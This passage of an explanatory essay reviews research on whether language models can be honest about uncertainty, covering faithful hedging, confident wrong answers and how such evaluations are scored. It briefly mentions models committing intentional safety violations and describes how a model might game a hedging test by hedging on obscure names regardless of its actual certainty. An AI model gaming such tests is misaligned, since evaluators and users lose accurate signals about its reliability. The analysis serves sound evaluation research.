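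Repeating a false answer doesn't make it honest either, although one of FAITH's labels suggests that it does. Dong and colleagues label a model as lacking knowledge but honest if its six samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. By that rule, a model that always answers "Chicago" is honest, but one that names a different city each time for Brenda Johnston is not. Agreement between samples measures certainty, but honesty also depends on how the model words its answer.

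Training models to be honest may do little about their unintentional errors. Yona and colleagues cite work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to intentional safety violations and found that the training didn't generalize to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

### Matching words to certainty

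Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should match its certainty, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model can be honest in this way without knowing which of its answers are true. They consider this kind of honesty achievable in principle because a model's certainty depends only on its weights, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the world.

Their main argument is that hedging keeps right answers that abstention would lose. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6. To avoid the 40 errors, it would have to withhold all 100 answers, including the 60 right ones. If it hedges each answer instead, the user still gets the 60 right ones, with a warning that applies to all 100.

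A model's hedges have to vary with its certainty about each answer, because the same hedge on every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. The table compares this standard with scoring that deducts one point for a wrong answer and ignores hedges.

| Model's certainty in its answer | Wording | Points | Do the words match the certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | "Honolulu" (right) | 1 | Yes |
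| 0.9 | "Chicago" (wrong) | −1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | "Selkirk" (right) | 1 | No |
| 0.6 | "Probably Selkirk, but I'm not sure" (right) | 1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | "Probably Edinburgh, but I'm not sure" (wrong) | −1 | Yes |

The main objection is to the second row, where a model that is certain and wrong passes. The errors that are hardest to detect would therefore mislead a user who trusts unhedged answers.

Yona and colleagues call such answers "honest mistakes" and concede that each is still a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one." In their view, only more knowledge can remove these errors, so developers should keep adding facts to models while training them to express the uncertainty that remains.

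That reply works best for knowledge gaps. Models can also be certain of a wrong answer when they have the correct fact stored, and adding the fact again may not help them recall it. Improving recall is another remedy, since thinking before answering recovered many stored facts in tests by Calderon and colleagues.

Yona and colleagues also suggest using uncertainty to decide when a model with search tools should look something up, but confident errors weaken this use too. A model that is wrongly certain that the answer is Chicago would have no reason to search, even though a search would probably correct it.

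Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a hedge can be limited to the one date or line of code in doubt, and that they don't propose hedging in creative writing. Developers would still have to train models when to hedge. Training examples are fixed, but a model's knowledge changes during training, so an example that trains it to answer "I don't know" may concern a fact it has learned.

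A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its own certainty. It could score well on questions where obscure names and low certainty usually go together. A better test would include obscure facts that the model reliably recalls and questions about famous people that it answers inconsistently. A model that relies on how obscure the name is would hedge on the first group and sound sure on the second.
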